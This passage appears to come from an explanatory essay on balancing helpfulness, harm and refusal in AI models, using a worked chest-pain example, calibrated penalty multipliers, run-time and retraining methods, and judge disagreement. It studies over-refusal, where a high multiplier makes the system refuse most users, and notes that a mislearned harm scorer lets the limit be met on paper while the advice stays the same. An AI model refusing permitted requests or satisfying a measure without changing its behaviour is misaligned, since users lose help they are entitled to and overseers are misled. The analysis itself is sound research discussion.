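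The chest case shows what the multiplier does. The earlier approval scores of +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C (refusal) favour the harmful answer. Suppose A has a harm score of 1, B has 0.2 because some users will still not see a doctor, and C has 0. With $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution gives the following results.

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Average harm cost | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
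| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.90 | −0.76 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.66 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.20 | +0.72 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.04 | +0.20 |

A limit of 0.20 on the average harm score leads to a multiplier of about 6. Raising the multiplier to 20 makes the system refuse most users, because only a refusal has a harm score of zero. If the developer also limits refusals to 5%, the multipliers settle at about 7.9 for harm and 1.9 for refusal. The probability of B rises to 0.94 and expected welfare to about +0.92, even though the main score still measures approval. But the result depends on the model that scores harm. If its training data came from people who saw nothing wrong with A, it would give A a low harm score, and the system could meet the limit without changing its advice.

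Chittepu and colleagues find the multiplier by sampling several answers to each of a small set of prompts. The average harm score falls steadily as the multiplier rises, so a binary search quickly finds the value that just meets the limit. They tested the method with best-of-n on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion weights. With smaller multipliers, the average harm score exceeded the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. For the Llama model, the calibrated multiplier was 0.6, and raising it to 2.0 made answers less helpful while reducing harm only marginally.

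On 1,024 test prompts for the Llama model, this method was the best of the run-time methods, according to specialised scoring models. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which retrains the weights, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which also retrains the weights, did better than both. Methods that guided individual tokens made answers less harmful than the unguided model's, but also less helpful.

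However, the multiplier made almost no difference when GPT-4o mini judged the best-of-n answers. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this judge merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. The multiplier may also have changed features that the specialised models score but most readers would not notice. Human ratings would help to settle this, and data on outcomes would help more.

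A limit on the average also doesn't control who is harmed. With a multiplier of 6, about 5% of users get answer A, and the average is the same whether they are a random 5% or exactly the 5% with a heart problem. A developer could set separate limits for different groups if the system can recognise them. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the multiplier may be wrong if real users ask different questions from those in the calibration set. They suggest estimating the multiplier on many resampled sets and using one of the higher values.

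Someone still has to decide what rate of wrongful refusal is acceptable, such as 5%. But outsiders can check a limit on refusals more easily than a weight in the reward function. An auditor can send an assistant 1,000 harmless requests and count the refusals without knowing its reward function.

### When both sides improve

Better information can make new results possible, beyond those a developer can choose among by setting limits. Suppose the sensitive checker asks each of the 585 people it flags one question, such as whether the tightness gets worse on stairs. Using the answers, it correctly identifies 88 of the 90 people at risk and clears 445 of the other 495. It then makes 88 right interventions and 50 wrong ones, which is better than the strict setting on both counts. If we subtract one point for each wrong intervention and a tenth of a point for each question, the net value is about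 +770.

Several experiments also improved one quality without an equal loss in another. Damani and colleagues nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task and lost less than one point of accuracy. Lin and Zhang's run-time methods reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Liang and colleagues' hindsight training made simulated shoppers better off and also raised accuracy on hallucination tests.

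Jelassi and colleagues improved accuracy and next-token loss together. In their method, the model writes short continuations of a text, and a frozen copy of the model computes internal activations for these and for the real continuation. Training rewards continuations whose activations resemble the real one's and penalises continuations that are too similar to each other. On programming tasks, the method matched or beat training on verifiable rewards without using any tests of the code, and its next-token loss was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. The gains held for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. But the target is still existing text, so in the chest case this method would learn to give answer A as often as people do.

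Changing a model's behaviour often leaves its general ability intact. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception, the smallest Llama model, lost 8.6 points, but only on the knowledge test. All five refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these tests would therefore have missed the extra errors.

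Truthfulness and welfare tend to rise together when the user can act on the truth, for example by not buying the wrong television. They can conflict when the user can't act on it. If someone asks the night before an exam whether they have studied enough, an honest "no" may keep them awake when it is too late to catch up.
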